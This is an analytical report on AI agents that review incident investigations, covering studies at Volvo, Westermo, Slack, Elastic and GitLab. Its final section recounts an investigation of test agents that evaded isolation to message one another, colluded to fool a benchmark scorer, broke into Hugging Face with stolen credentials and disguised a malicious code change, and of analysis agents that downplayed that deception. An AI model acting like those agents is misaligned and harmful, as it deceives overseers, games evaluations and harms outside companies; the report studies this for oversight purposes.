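The workflow did better than the single agent on every measure of accuracy, but the sample is tiny. In three incidents only the workflow found the faulty file, and in one only the single agent did. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven across four incidents would occur more than 60% of the time.

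Reviewing the typical incident cost 8.5 times as much with the workflow as with the single agent. That is still little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, but the same money would pay for eight runs of the single agent. Seegers and colleagues didn't test whether pooling eight such runs would have done as well.

Part of the improvement came from better ranking. The single agent's first explanation pointed to the right code in six incidents and its second in eight, so it sometimes found the right place but ranked another explanation higher. A better adjudicator could correct that without any new findings.

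### Findings that only one analyst made

At least one of two Volvo engineers accepted an explanation from the workflow in nine of the 12 incidents. In eight of those nine, the highest-ranked accepted explanation combined the work of two or more analysts. However, the workflow ranks explanations higher when several analysts reach them, and the engineers rated only the top three, so they were less likely to see an explanation that only one analyst had proposed. The explanations they rejected may also have had several contributors just as often. These results therefore don't show that an explanation from only one analyst is probably wrong.

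In the ninth incident, mentioned earlier, only the analyst that had received the reporter's theory was fully right, and both engineers gave its explanation full marks. If the designers had discarded the theory to keep every analyst from anchoring on it, they would have lost this explanation.

Another incident shows the opposite risk. A truck that was supposed to stop at the edge of a ramp sometimes drove onto the ramp. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control, which he thought needed hysteresis, a margin that stops a system from switching back and forth around a threshold. Hysteresis was indeed missing, but from the component that searched for impassable terrain. That search ran only below a certain speed, so the brief excess switched it off and the truck failed to detect the edge.

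All three of the single agent's explanations followed the reporter's theory that the problem was braking. In the workflow, one analyst who had never seen that theory traced the excess speed to the terrain search. The analyst could do this because the neutral version of the ticket removed only the reporter's interpretation and kept the observation about speed. Both engineers accepted the explanation, but the workflow ranked it third because only one analyst had found it.

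This incident still counts among the eight with several contributors because one engineer also accepted the top-ranked explanation, which named none of the code that the fix changed. So in two of the 12 incidents, both engineers accepted an explanation that came from a single analyst, and the workflow ranked it second in one and third in the other. A critic's new claims would face the same disadvantage, since no primary analyst has made them.

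Of the analysts, the one that receives the reporter's theory works most like a critic, because it must look for evidence against the theory as well as for it. In one incident, a truck stopped unloading when its trailer tilted too far, but finished after a remote restart even though the tilt hadn't changed. The reporter suspected the choice of unloading spot. While testing that theory, the analyst found that the restart created a new tilt check, which reported a safe angle until its timer ran out. But three other analysts found the same fault without the theory, so its marginal contribution was zero. Over the six incidents with a theory, this analyst contributed to four accepted explanations and was the only source of one.

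The analyst that looked for alternative explanations contributed to six of the nine accepted explanations but was never the only source. The analyst that looked for recent code changes reported nothing in 11 incidents, and the engineers rejected the only explanation it gave. That is a poor result, but an agent that reports nothing when it finds nothing takes up little of an adjudicator's time.

All the analysts started from the same chronology, so they could all miss a cause that it leaves out. The code that selects the chronology's contents looks for unusual signals and may omit a cause that produces none, such as a message that never arrived. A critic with a list of the messages the system should have sent would be more likely to notice that one was missing.

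### More agents without a second reading

A study at the Swedish company Westermo found no consistent benefit from using several agents. Westermo tests the software of its network devices every night, and engineers then work out why some tests failed. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues built single-agent and multi-agent versions of an AI investigator, both using GPT-5.4 (*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, 2026). Six employees rated a report from each version on two real failures.

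The single agent received higher median ratings on all six criteria for one failure, and the group of agents received higher ones for the other. In a discussion afterwards, the employees mostly saw no systematic difference between the two. The researchers also ran each version 30 times on each failure. The single agent took about 40 seconds and cost about $0.07, while the group took about 130 seconds and cost about $0.15. The single agent reached the same conclusion more consistently, but the study had no independent answer key, so that conclusion could have been wrong.

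At Volvo, several analysts try to explain the same incident independently. At Westermo, one agent fetched the test data, another identified the devices involved, a third analysed the logs and a fourth wrote the report. No agent gave a second opinion on the logs, so the group had no obvious way to find what its log analyst had missed. Jansson and colleagues acknowledge that details could also be lost at each handover. Their result is a good reason not to split up a simple task, but it is weak evidence about critics.

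The employees all rated the same reports. Reports varied from run to run, so a different selection might have changed the ratings. The researchers also adapted the group's instructions from the single agent's, so a design optimised for several agents might do better.

The employees' comments on reading the reports are more useful for designing a critic. One worried that if the agent describes part of the system as normal, "then you might not even think about looking there". A critic that reads such a report could make the same mistake. The employees also valued the log entries that a report cited, even when they rejected its conclusion. Similarly, in two incidents where the Volvo engineers accepted none of the explanations, both engineers still found that the chronology narrowed the search to the right area. A critic should therefore cite the relevant log entries with each objection, because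 the entries can be useful even if the critic's explanation is wrong.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, report a much larger advantage for general-purpose agents. They ran each of four models in a commercial coding agent (OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code) and in two older systems designed for root cause analysis. The coding agents' first answer was right 36.1% of the time on average, compared with 17.9% for RCA-Agent and 5.6% for mABC, in which several specialised agents collaborate.

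This comparison doesn't show that collaboration makes diagnosis worse, because the coding agents have much better tools for running code and managing long tasks, which could account for the whole difference. Huang and colleagues also have an interest in showing that the older systems do badly, since they are promoting their own system, which adds diagnostic knowledge to a coding agent. They also tested their system without its verification step, but that step checks the lessons the system learns from past incidents before it stores them. It doesn't check diagnoses, so the test isn't evidence about critics.

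One of their examples shows why a critic might repeat an analyst's mistake without being anchored. An agent investigating a slow telecom system blamed a network error counter because it showed the largest jump, but on that system the counter is always erratic under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor, whose readings had risen by less but from almost nothing. Someone who knew the system would have discounted the counter, but a blind critic running on the same model would probably give the same jump too much weight. To avoid the mistake, the critic would need a record of how the system normally behaves, or access to someone who knows.

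In another example, an engineer blamed the failure on a sharp drop in database connections. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped, and further investigation traced the failure to an overloaded processor elsewhere. Trying the fix exposed the error more conclusively than arguing about the logs could have. When a critic and an analyst disagree about the cause, a simple test in a copy of the system may settle the question faster than more debate.

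### Telling an analyst to look again

Raj and colleagues came closer to testing analysis with and without a critic, because they instructed an analyst to challenge a diagnosis and look for unread evidence, which is part of a critic's job. On their 50 longest runs, this instruction raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608, while an instruction just to reconsider raised it to 0.479.

On the benchmark of 148 runs, the extra work raised the average cost of an Opus 4.8 diagnosis from $1.59 to $3.43, compared with $6.52 for four separate diagnoses and a vote. With the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 scored about as well as Claude Fable 5 at 64% of the cost. A team might therefore get more from a cheaper critic with time to search than from a stronger one that reads the evidence once.

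Judging by the scores on a third set of 33 runs, Opus 4.8 went from three correct diagnoses to five, and GPT-5.5 from six to eight. With numbers this small, the results are encouraging mainly because they are in the same direction as those from the larger sets.

However, Raj and colleagues found that the extra search made no difference to Opus 4.8's score on the third of runs with the longest logs, in either the 50-run set or the 33-run set. Three more turns may have covered too little of what was left to read. If so, a critic for a very large investigation will need to be told which part of the evidence to search.

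They also compared this method with a specialised auditor at finding faults in the benchmark itself. One extra turn had let Opus 4.8 find half of the faults without false alarms. The auditor, using the same model and evidence, found 83%, but only 51% of its reports were right. The extra turn would suit a team better than the auditor unless the team has time to check the auditor's reports.

Raj and colleagues work for Scale AI and were testing their own method, so some caution is appropriate. A separate critic might do better than their searcher because it might stick less to the first diagnosis, or worse because it would have to spend some of its effort learning what the analyst already knew.

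### Deciding whether a diagnosis is right

The two Volvo engineers gave the same explanation the same score only 31% of the time, although both worked on the trucks' software, knew the real fix and used the same five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the explanation had identified the defect. One engineer accepted an explanation in nine incidents and the other in only four, all among the first engineer's nine.

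This five-incident difference between the engineers is larger than the two-incident difference between the workflow and the single agent. If a company asked one engineer to rate reports with a critic and another to rate reports without one, it could easily mistake a difference in strictness for an effect of the critic. The Volvo engineers did not rate the single agent's explanations, so it can be compared with the workflow only on code locations.

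Code locations are an objective but incomplete measure of whether an explanation is right. In three incidents, the workflow named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. In another, it named none of the changed code, yet both engineers accepted its first explanation. That fix was hard to match because it had changed 17 files.

Language models aren't an easy substitute for the engineers. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted an explanation in five incidents and Claude Sonnet 5 in nine. Claude's nine were the same as the more lenient engineer's, but it gave the same score as that engineer on only 28% of the individual explanations. Claude had also written the explanations it was judging.

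Automatic comparison of wording is worse. In one incident from Tran and colleagues, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers, stopped Google Cloud customers from attaching files to support requests. A model gave the cause as "the backend service, API, or database". This was wrong, but it scored well because it repeated words about uploading files from the problem description. If a team used such a score to test a critic, the critic could raise its score just by restating the symptoms.

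Even a perfect assessment of root causes would leave out much of what a critic is meant to find. A code fix shows which defect engineers repaired, but not why an alarm failed or why nobody had a backup. Published incident reports contain only what the company chose to disclose. In the migration example, a critic that pointed out the agent's unnecessary permission to delete data might get no credit in any of these studies, because they score the cause of the failure, not the share of material facts in a review.

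Larger samples would settle some of the other questions. In the Volvo sample, the workflow did better at finding the faulty file in a quarter of the incidents and worse in one in 12. If its true advantage is that large, a study would need about 90 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a critic made a smaller difference, the study would need more incidents. The same people should also rate the reports produced with and without the critic, and they shouldn't know which is which.

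## Critics in daily use by security teams

Security teams at Slack, Elastic and GitLab have published accounts of how they use AI agents in their everyday work. The work usually starts with an alert, an automatic warning that an event might be an attack. Many alerts turn out to be harmless, so the agents spend much of their effort ruling out attacks, whereas an incident review starts from something that definitely went wrong. The accounts are still useful because the agents work on large amounts of messy evidence that nobody has prepared for an experiment.

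### Slack's Director, Experts and Critic

Slack's first version, in May 2025, was little more than a 300-word prompt. According to Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*, it sometimes produced excellent results and sometimes jumped to a convenient conclusion without questioning its methods. Telling it to question its evidence had mixed success. The engineers then made questioning the evidence a separate task with its own model call and a fixed output format, and the behaviour became much more predictable.

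The current system has three roles. A Director plans the investigation and asks questions. Four Experts answer them, each using its own data sources on access, cloud infrastructure, source code or threat intelligence. A Critic reviews their findings. In the first phase the Director questions all four Experts, so that no data source goes unexamined. Later it questions one Expert at a time and decides when to stop. The Experts run on cheap models, the Critic on a more expensive one and the Director on the most expensive.

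The Critic has two tasks. In the first, the Review, it reads a summary of all the Experts' findings and gives each finding a credibility score. The full evidence would be too long to include, so the Critic has four tools for inspecting it, none of which runs a new search. Two of them open any search an Expert ran, along with its result. The other two list the tools each Expert had, so the Critic can notice when an Expert chose a poor tool or when the Director asked an Expert who had no means of answering.

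In the second task, the Critic builds a timeline without using tools. It works from the latest Review, the previous timeline and the Director's Journal, which is a running log of decisions, observations and hypotheses. It leaves out duplicates and events without credible evidence, then names up to three gaps.

Slack published edited extracts from a case in which an alert warned that someone had loaded a kernel module, a piece of code that extends the core of an operating system. A developer had actually installed a package, and the detection rule had reacted to the name of a script. The Critic's timeline listed three gaps, including that an analyst had looked for a parent process under the wrong field name and searched the wrong path for module commands. Catching such errors is valuable because the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' study readily treated an empty search as a sign that nothing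 had happened. A tool that showed only the Experts' conclusions would have hidden the mistake.

### What the scores mean

The table shows how the Critic scored 170,000 findings. The numbers in the last column follow from Slack's percentages.

| Score | Label | Evidence | Share | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources, nothing pointing the other way | 37.7% | 64,000 |
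| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One source corroborates it | 25.4% | 43,000 |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | Mixed | 11.1% | 19,000 |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | Poor | 10.4% | 18,000 |
| 0.0–0.29 | Misguided | None, or the Expert misread it | 15.4% | 26,000 |

The two lowest groups add up to 25.8% of findings, or almost 44,000 rated below "plausible". These ratings come from one model rating the work of others, so 25.8% is not the Experts' error rate. Slack does not report how often people checked the scores or agreed with them.

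Slack's engineers acknowledge that the Review might give false assurance, since it also comes from a language model. To reduce this risk, they use a stronger model for the Critic, tell it to judge only the findings the Experts submitted, and require the surviving findings to fit together in the timeline. These precautions are sensible, but Slack gives no measurement of whether they work. It also isn't clear how many scores rest on evidence the Critic opened, though a script could count them because Slack's software records every tool call.

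### Who found the exposed credential

In Slack's best example of a critic finding an omission, an alert flagged a sequence of commands that can indicate a break-in. The agents traced the chain of processes behind the commands and concluded that a legitimate monitoring job had run them. The critic noticed that they had missed a credential exposed in the command line of another process further up the chain.

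The Expert assessed the handling of credentials as secure and did not mention the exposed credential in its findings. The Critic was the first to raise it, while reviewing the Expert's work, and the Director then turned the investigation towards it. The final report recommended escalating the case and following up on the Expert's failure. Slack passed the problem to the team that owned the service.

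Slack doesn't explain how the Critic noticed. Most likely, one of the Expert's searches had returned the command line and the Critic opened the result. If so, the Expert had the fact in its search results but did not report it, like the analyst in the invented migration example whose report left out the row-count warning.

The Expert's mistake may also have helped, because its claim about secure handling gave the Critic a reason to look at credentials. If the Expert hadn't mentioned them, a critic that strictly followed the instruction to judge only submitted findings would have had nothing to judge. Slack described that instruction four months after publishing the example, so it may not have applied at the time. The instruction still has a drawback for anyone copying the design, since it can prevent useful findings as well as invented ones.

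This is a single case, chosen by the company that built the system. Slack reports that its agents often make unprompted discoveries, such as weaknesses in access policies and problematic code, but it doesn't say how many came from the Critic.

### How a filter creates omissions

Slack's Critic mostly filters findings. If Experts produce 100 findings, of which 80 are true, and a critic rejects 18 false findings and eight true ones, the share of true findings among the rest rises from 80% to 97%, but the investigation loses a tenth of its true findings. A critic that rejected 26 findings at random would lose about 21 true ones and leave the share at 80%. Both critics reject the same number of findings, so Slack's 25.8% rejection rate could come from either.

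True findings are probably more common in the "speculative" group than in the "misguided" one. Evidence is often poor at the start of an investigation, when an analyst has noticed one odd login and hasn't yet looked further. Slack keeps speculation off the timeline, which is reasonable for a chronology of established events. A safer design would send speculative findings back to the Director as questions, so that someone looks for better evidence before the pipeline drops them. The Critic's list of gaps could do some of this, but it is limited to three.

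The timeline removes more findings. Slack's engineers explain that a hallucination can survive only if it fits the evidence better than the real observations that compete with it. But the same rule works against a true finding that contradicts a mistaken account of the incident. It could have removed the correct explanation of why Volvo's truck drove onto the ramp, which only one analyst had found.

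A lost finding may also be hard to recover. Slack passes no conversation history from one round to the next, so the Critic builds each timeline from the three documents it receives. If the Critic drops a finding in the first round, the timeline it starts with in the second won't include that finding unless an Expert reports it again or the Director wrote it in the Journal. A simple remedy would be to keep rejected findings in a separate file and have the Critic reread them before the investigation closes.

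The Director works mostly from the timeline and the high-scoring findings, which keeps many weak claims from reaching it. Disputes can still reach it, since its report on the exposed credential mentioned that the Expert and the Critic disagreed. Slack's engineers also want staff to use the scores to see which conclusions need scrutiny, so a person could look through the rejected findings.

Slack gives every agent, including the Critic, the Director's Journal. In the kernel-module case, the Director wrote "Preliminary assessment: false positive" in the Journal about five minutes before it noted that all four Experts agreed. The Experts had probably read the Director's opinion before giving their own, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, although the conclusion was right. Slack recognises this danger and describes the Journal as a compromise, because sharing too much makes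 agents prone to confirmation bias and sharing too little makes the investigation incoherent.

### Elastic's final reviewer

Elastic, which makes search and security software, has a reviewer with much less access to the evidence. Elastic describes a pipeline that first runs ordinary database queries to close alerts with a known harmless explanation, such as a login from a company address. For the rest, it collects background from more than 20 data sources and gives it to an Initial Triage agent, which closes any alert it is highly confident is a false positive. Otherwise the software opens a case and sends it to specialised agents, such as those for macOS and Amazon's cloud.

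These specialists may describe only what happened. Their instructions forbid words such as "benign" or "malicious", so that one specialist's interpretation doesn't bias the final verdict. A Final Review agent then reads the whole case, decides whether the alert was real, and writes a report with a timeline and recommended actions. If the agent is highly confident that the alert was a false positive, the software closes the case.

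The Final Review agent can dismiss an alert that the Initial Triage agent classified as real, or treat an alert as real if the earlier agent dismissed it with low confidence. But it never receives alerts that the queries or the Initial Triage agent have already closed, so it can't correct a confident early mistake. Such a mistake is the most likely way for a real attack to be missed. Elastic does not report how often the final verdict differs from the first, or which is right more often.

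The reviewer also has few ways to find an omission inside a case. It can read the case and search Elastic's published research on attacks, but it can't query the logs. Elastic chose this restriction to keep the agent from hallucinating or starting its own investigation. As a result, if a specialist leaves a fact from a search result out of its comment, the reviewer usually can't recover it. Slack's Critic can open the search result, which may be how it found the credential. Elastic's reviewer also reads the Initial Triage agent's verdict, so it could anchor on that verdict even though the specialists give none.

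Some limits on the specialists make omissions more likely. The macOS agent has 120 seconds, follows the chain of parent processes for at most two steps, and stops at busy programs such as Python and Terminal. These limits usually save effort without losing anything important. But Slack's exposed credential belonged to an ancestor of the process that caused the alert, where such limits could stop an agent from looking.

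Elastic gives another example in an account of how it cut costs. One forensics agent kept finding one more thing to check, each with a good reason, and made 14 to 19 model calls per alert despite a stated limit of 12 rounds. The team replaced the limit with three named steps and an instruction to give a verdict without pursuing the remaining hypotheses. The agent then made seven to nine calls. Elastic advises teams to check that the output hasn't become worse, but it suggests testing on only two to four conversations per agent and doesn't report what the shorter investigations missed. Raj and colleagues found that extra searching improved diagnoses on long logs and made them worse on short ones, so shorter investigations may be harmless for routine alerts but lead to worse verdicts on complicated ones. At a minimum, the agent could give the final reviewer a list of the hypotheses it didn't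 test.

Elastic's reviewer probably shares many blind spots with the agents it reviews, because they almost always use the same model. In *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, Jewitt analyses 36,822 conversations and reports that about 99.3% of agent runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final reviewer does have a different role, and it reads several specialists' comments together.

Jewitt compares this pipeline with a single agent that loads instructions for different kinds of investigation as it needs them. For a Windows alert, the pipeline cost $0.69 and the single agent cost $3.42. In a smaller test on four macOS alerts, a specialist with fixed instructions traced the parent processes every time, while the single agent skipped that step twice. Fixed instructions may prevent some omissions before a critic has to look for them, but the sample is too small to be sure. Chance alone would produce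 a split at least that uneven about 43% of the time. Neither comparison tested the pipeline without its final reviewer, so they don't show what the reviewer contributes.

### A higher score without a critic

Elastic also reports that the share of correct AI verdicts rose from 60% to 92%, but this came from a different pipeline in which no agent reviews another's work, so it isn't evidence that critics help. In that pipeline, one agent looks for patterns in past cases, another investigates and a third writes the summary. The team attributes the gain to better background information, including instructions for each detection rule and the reasons analysts gave for closing similar cases in the past 30 days.

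The measure can also overstate how well the AI performs, because a verdict counts as correct if it matches the reason the human analyst gave for closing the case. Elastic gives the hypothetical example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" would agree with the analysts on 96% of those alerts and miss the two that mattered. Analysts also see the AI's verdict before they decide, and they can now close a case with one click on a button marked "AI Correct", so some of the agreement may come from analysts following the AI.

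Critic designers can learn more from the early failure. When 40% of the verdicts were wrong, analysts stopped reading the AI's summaries because working through a wrong paragraph took longer than investigating the alert themselves. Analysts could also stop reading a critic whose new claims are mostly false, and so miss the true ones.

### GitLab's search for attacks that set off no alert

GitLab, which makes software for storing and managing code, built an agent that focuses more narrowly on finding gaps. GitLab (2026) describes how its security engineers run the agent on closed incidents to find which of the attacker's actions should have caused an alert but did not. People used to do this by reading through each incident, which was slow and easy to put off when the next one arrived.

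The engineers first tried a ready-made security agent. Its suggestions were generally valid but sometimes too general to use, because it didn't know which logs GitLab keeps or how its alerts work. They then wrote their own agent, with a prompt of 1,870 words. It works in three steps:

1. List each separate action the attacker took, according to the incident record.
2. Decide whether an existing alert would have caught that action.
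3. If not, describe the gap, the log that could reveal such an action, and an alert to add.

In GitLab's example, an attacker used a valid access token to log in to one of the company's secondary systems. No alert fired because GitLab had no baseline of normal logins to that system. The agent proposed an alert for any account that logs in there for the first time in 90 days. A human engineer checks each finding before it becomes a task, partly because an undocumented alert may already cover the gap.

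This method makes a list and checks each item, rather than asking the vague question "what is missing?" The procedure that worked best for Fox and colleagues on medical notes was similar, but it took its list from the original conversation, whereas GitLab's agent takes its list from the incident record. The agent can find that no alert covered a known action, but it can't find an action that the investigators overlooked unless the record contains some trace of it. GitLab's engineers acknowledge that the agent can reason only about what people wrote down, and they report better results on incidents with detailed timelines.

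To find missing actions, the agent would need either the original logs or an outside list of what attackers usually do. GitLab already uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, but mainly to label gaps the agent has found. The agent could also use the catalogue to look for stages of the attack that the record doesn't explain. For example, if the record describes stolen data but not how the attacker got in, the review probably has a gap.

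This gap-finding agent has instructions in its prompt to propose only alerts that GitLab's existing logs can support, and to avoid alerts that would cause many false alarms unless there is a reliable way to tune them. This keeps impractical ideas out of the engineers' backlog. However, the agent might leave out a real gap because it has no good alert to suggest, and the most important gap may be an action that left no trace in any log. Asking the agent to list every gap first, and to propose alerts separately, would reduce this risk.

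GitLab doesn't report how many gaps the agent finds, how many of those the engineers reject or how many lead to useful alerts. The team rewrites the prompt whenever the agent misses something obvious, but this only corrects omissions that a person notices.

### Measurements the companies could make

Company accounts are good evidence of what a team built, what it costs and which problems came up in use, but much weaker evidence that a critic finds what other analysts missed. None of the three companies reports how many omissions its reviewer caught or overlooked, compares the same cases with and without the reviewer, or cites an outside check of its results. Elastic and GitLab also sell the platforms they built their agents on, so they have a commercial reason to publish successes.

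Slack could estimate the harm done by its filter with fairly little work. If its engineers checked a random sample of 400 of the 44,000 rejected findings and 20 proved true, that would imply the Critic had rejected about 2,200 true findings, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1,400 to 3,300. They could then check whether any of those findings would have changed an investigation. Because the Critic is a separate step, they could also run a set of past alerts without it and compare the reports.

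Elastic labels each alert that it closes automatically and records the reason, so it could do something similar. Real attacks are rare, however, so a small sample can't provide much reassurance. If analysts re-examined 300 randomly chosen closures and found no real attack, the true rate of missed attacks could still be as high as 1%, or up to 50 a month for a team whose agent closed 5,000 alerts a month.

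Samples like these can reveal facts that a critic threw away and attacks that an earlier step dismissed, but not facts that no agent raised. To find those, a team needs cases where it already knows the answer. GitLab could create such cases because the same engineers run simulated attacks on its systems to check that the right alerts fire. They could switch off one alert, simulate the attack, have people who don't know about the change write up the incident, and see whether the agent finds the gap. GitLab also labels real incidents that did not begin with an alert, and these could supplement the simulated ones. The team's usual performance figures are less suitable. Those in GitLab's *Signals Engineering Team (SET)* include the ratio of true to false alerts, which doesn't change when an attack sets off no alert.

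## The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face published their agents' mistakes, which companies that use agents to investigate incidents seldom do. The investigators asked some agents to review the work of others and ran several checks for missing evidence, though none of the agents had the title of critic.

The attack grew out of OpenAI's tests of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring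 worked, and they broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and the next day it connected that activity to the attack.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how the investigation went. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, one per agent, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. To read all the transcripts between them in six days, each investigator would have had to finish about 72 a day.

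The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, and one agent often managed a large tree of other agents. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Much of this came from sweeps, in which the model read every transcript looking for one type of behaviour. For each stretch of text, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, consulted some of the transcripts and wrote its conclusions. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set, including one for agents that deceived humans and one for agents that tried to warn them.

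The investigators also read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, but an agent had usually picked the parts out. They found the agents' work difficult to check because a single message or line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, and the agents' write-ups were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators had to defer substantially to the agents.

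GPT-5.6 Sol was not a neutral analyst, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on it. Nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but aren't confident that they would have detected any.

OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, supplied the data and could remove confidential material from their report. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls.

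### Errors in the analysis

One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice the gap for some time. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The definition used in a search could change the result considerably. One sweep classed at least 20% of the agents as clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other ways of cheating the scorer. The investigators think 20% is probably too low, because the model seems to have applied a narrow definition of the behaviour. A critic that saw only the 20% figure could not tell how much it depended on the definition.

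Some searches produced many false findings. The search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. The investigators also told an agent to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting, which is close to asking a critic "what else is there?" Many of its claims did not hold up, though it found some good examples of conflict between agents.

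The investigators included other results in the report without much checking. An analysis agent examined why 100 agents had joined the attack and concluded that 97 of them did so to get access to the scorer or information about it. This supports one of the report's main conclusions, but the investigators had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. They also added some episodes after leaving OpenAI, when they could no longer check the transcripts. In one, an agent seemed ready to sabotage its own task to help the other agents, but the write-up didn't make clear whether anyone had confirmed that it did.

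GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues worry that their account may therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, or may overstate how well the agents worked together. This bias is harder to spot than missing data, because a summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of these errors. But they say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

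### A second opinion that made the error worse

One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft change to a private Hugging Face code repository. The agent described the change as temporary network diagnostics, apparently to make it look harmless to anyone at Hugging Face who saw it. The investigators consider this one of the strongest examples they know of the agents trying to deceive people.

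An analysis agent wrote up the episode from the transcript but did not clearly say that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, which in the investigators' view made its analysis "substantially misleading". The investigators then had another analysis agent review the same behaviour. This second agent should have objected that the write-up played down a deception, but it said the first agent may have *overstated* how concerning the behaviour was. It argued that the attacking agent had approval from the other agents on the message board and, as far as the attacking agent knew, might also have had the repository owner's approval.

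This is a poor argument. The other agents on the board had no authority over Hugging Face's code, and most of them were attacking the company too. An agent that gets into a repository with stolen credentials has little reason to think the owner approves. The agent would also have had no need for a misleading description if the owner had approved.

Neither analysis agent told an obvious lie, and the investigators have no specific evidence that either understated the deception on purpose. A simpler explanation is that both accepted the attacking agent's view of the episode, in which the board's approval looked like permission. The investigators' analysis agents ran on the same model, so one would expect correlated errors like this. The second agent probably had enough evidence to recognise the deception, since it cited the approvals. Models can often recognise a named type of misconduct in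 a transcript, as the strongest auditors did in the MALT test, but this review required them to judge whether an excuse was valid.

If the investigators had relied on the two agents, the review would have left them worse off, because both agents judged the episode not very serious and the second was further from the truth than the first.

Reversing every charitable verdict would also be a mistake. In another transcript, an attacking agent considered a way of running code that would be "less suspicious", which sounds like an attempt to avoid human attention. An analysis agent argued from the context that the attacker was thinking of an automatic filter. That reading may well be right, and the investigators published it alongside the example.

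More specific questions might have helped a reviewer assess the draft change, such as whether the description matched what the change did and who had the authority to approve it. Both questions direct attention to facts outside the attacking agent's point of view. The investigators got somewhat better results by adjusting their prompts, but they didn't test these questions.

### Tracing messages to their authors

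The check that exposed the largest gap compared the board messages stored on the server with the transcripts of what each agent did. It did not rely on an agent's opinion of anyone's analysis. If the set of transcripts was complete, every message should be traceable to the point in a transcript where an agent wrote it.

For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To check how many others the search had missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding pieces of files, and looked for the writers. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the writers of only three.

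OpenAI searched more closely and traced six of the 15 to their authors. It then did the same for a random sample of 2,000 messages. About 300 of these were very clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of them. Allowing for some authors that the search had missed, coverage was roughly 30%.

| Search | Transcripts searched | Messages checked | Traced | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
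| Investigators' first search | about 285 | 15 about the attack | 20% | 4–48% |
| OpenAI's closer search | about 285 | the same 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| OpenAI's larger sample | about 285 | about 300 about the attack | 25% | 20–30% |
| Investigators' final search | about 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 93% | 86–97% |

The intervals account for sample size but not for authors that a search overlooked, and that error can be large. If the six authors OpenAI found included the three the investigators found, the first search missed half of those it could have found. It would have been wrong to conclude that the other 12 authors were all absent from the dataset.

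Fifteen messages were too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that a lot was missing. OpenAI's larger sample then confirmed this, which is fairly strong evidence because OpenAI had no obvious interest in showing that its own selection covered less than a third of the attack's messages.

The finding also changed the investigation. On 3 August, the investigators had proposed using a broader dataset, but OpenAI kept the existing one because assembling more data would have taken substantial extra time. On 7 August, the investigators submitted a draft that warned that their transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. Five days later, OpenAI shared its replication and invited them back to study a more complete dataset.

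OpenAI produced the new set with a much simpler search. It selected the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July, for the two models involved, that mentioned the message board's location. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators drew another 100 messages and told an agent to search exhaustively for who wrote them, trying other methods if a search failed. The agent found the exact action that wrote 93 of the messages, identified a likely author for six, and found no author for one. Most of the six came from agents whose transcripts had ended early or lost a section.

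Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first figure, because tracing 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in the dataset is compatible with a true share just under 95%.

AI agents also did the tracing, but their unreliability mattered less here. Anyone can check the passage an agent cites when it claims to have found an author. If an agent misses an author, the dataset looks less complete than it is, which is the safer mistake. The method resembles capture–recapture, but it uses a stored list of messages instead of assuming that two readers miss things independently.

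Its main limit is that it covers only the messages on that list. Agents sometimes communicated through outside services or other parts of the same server. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the server. The investigators had a similar impression but didn't examine this carefully.
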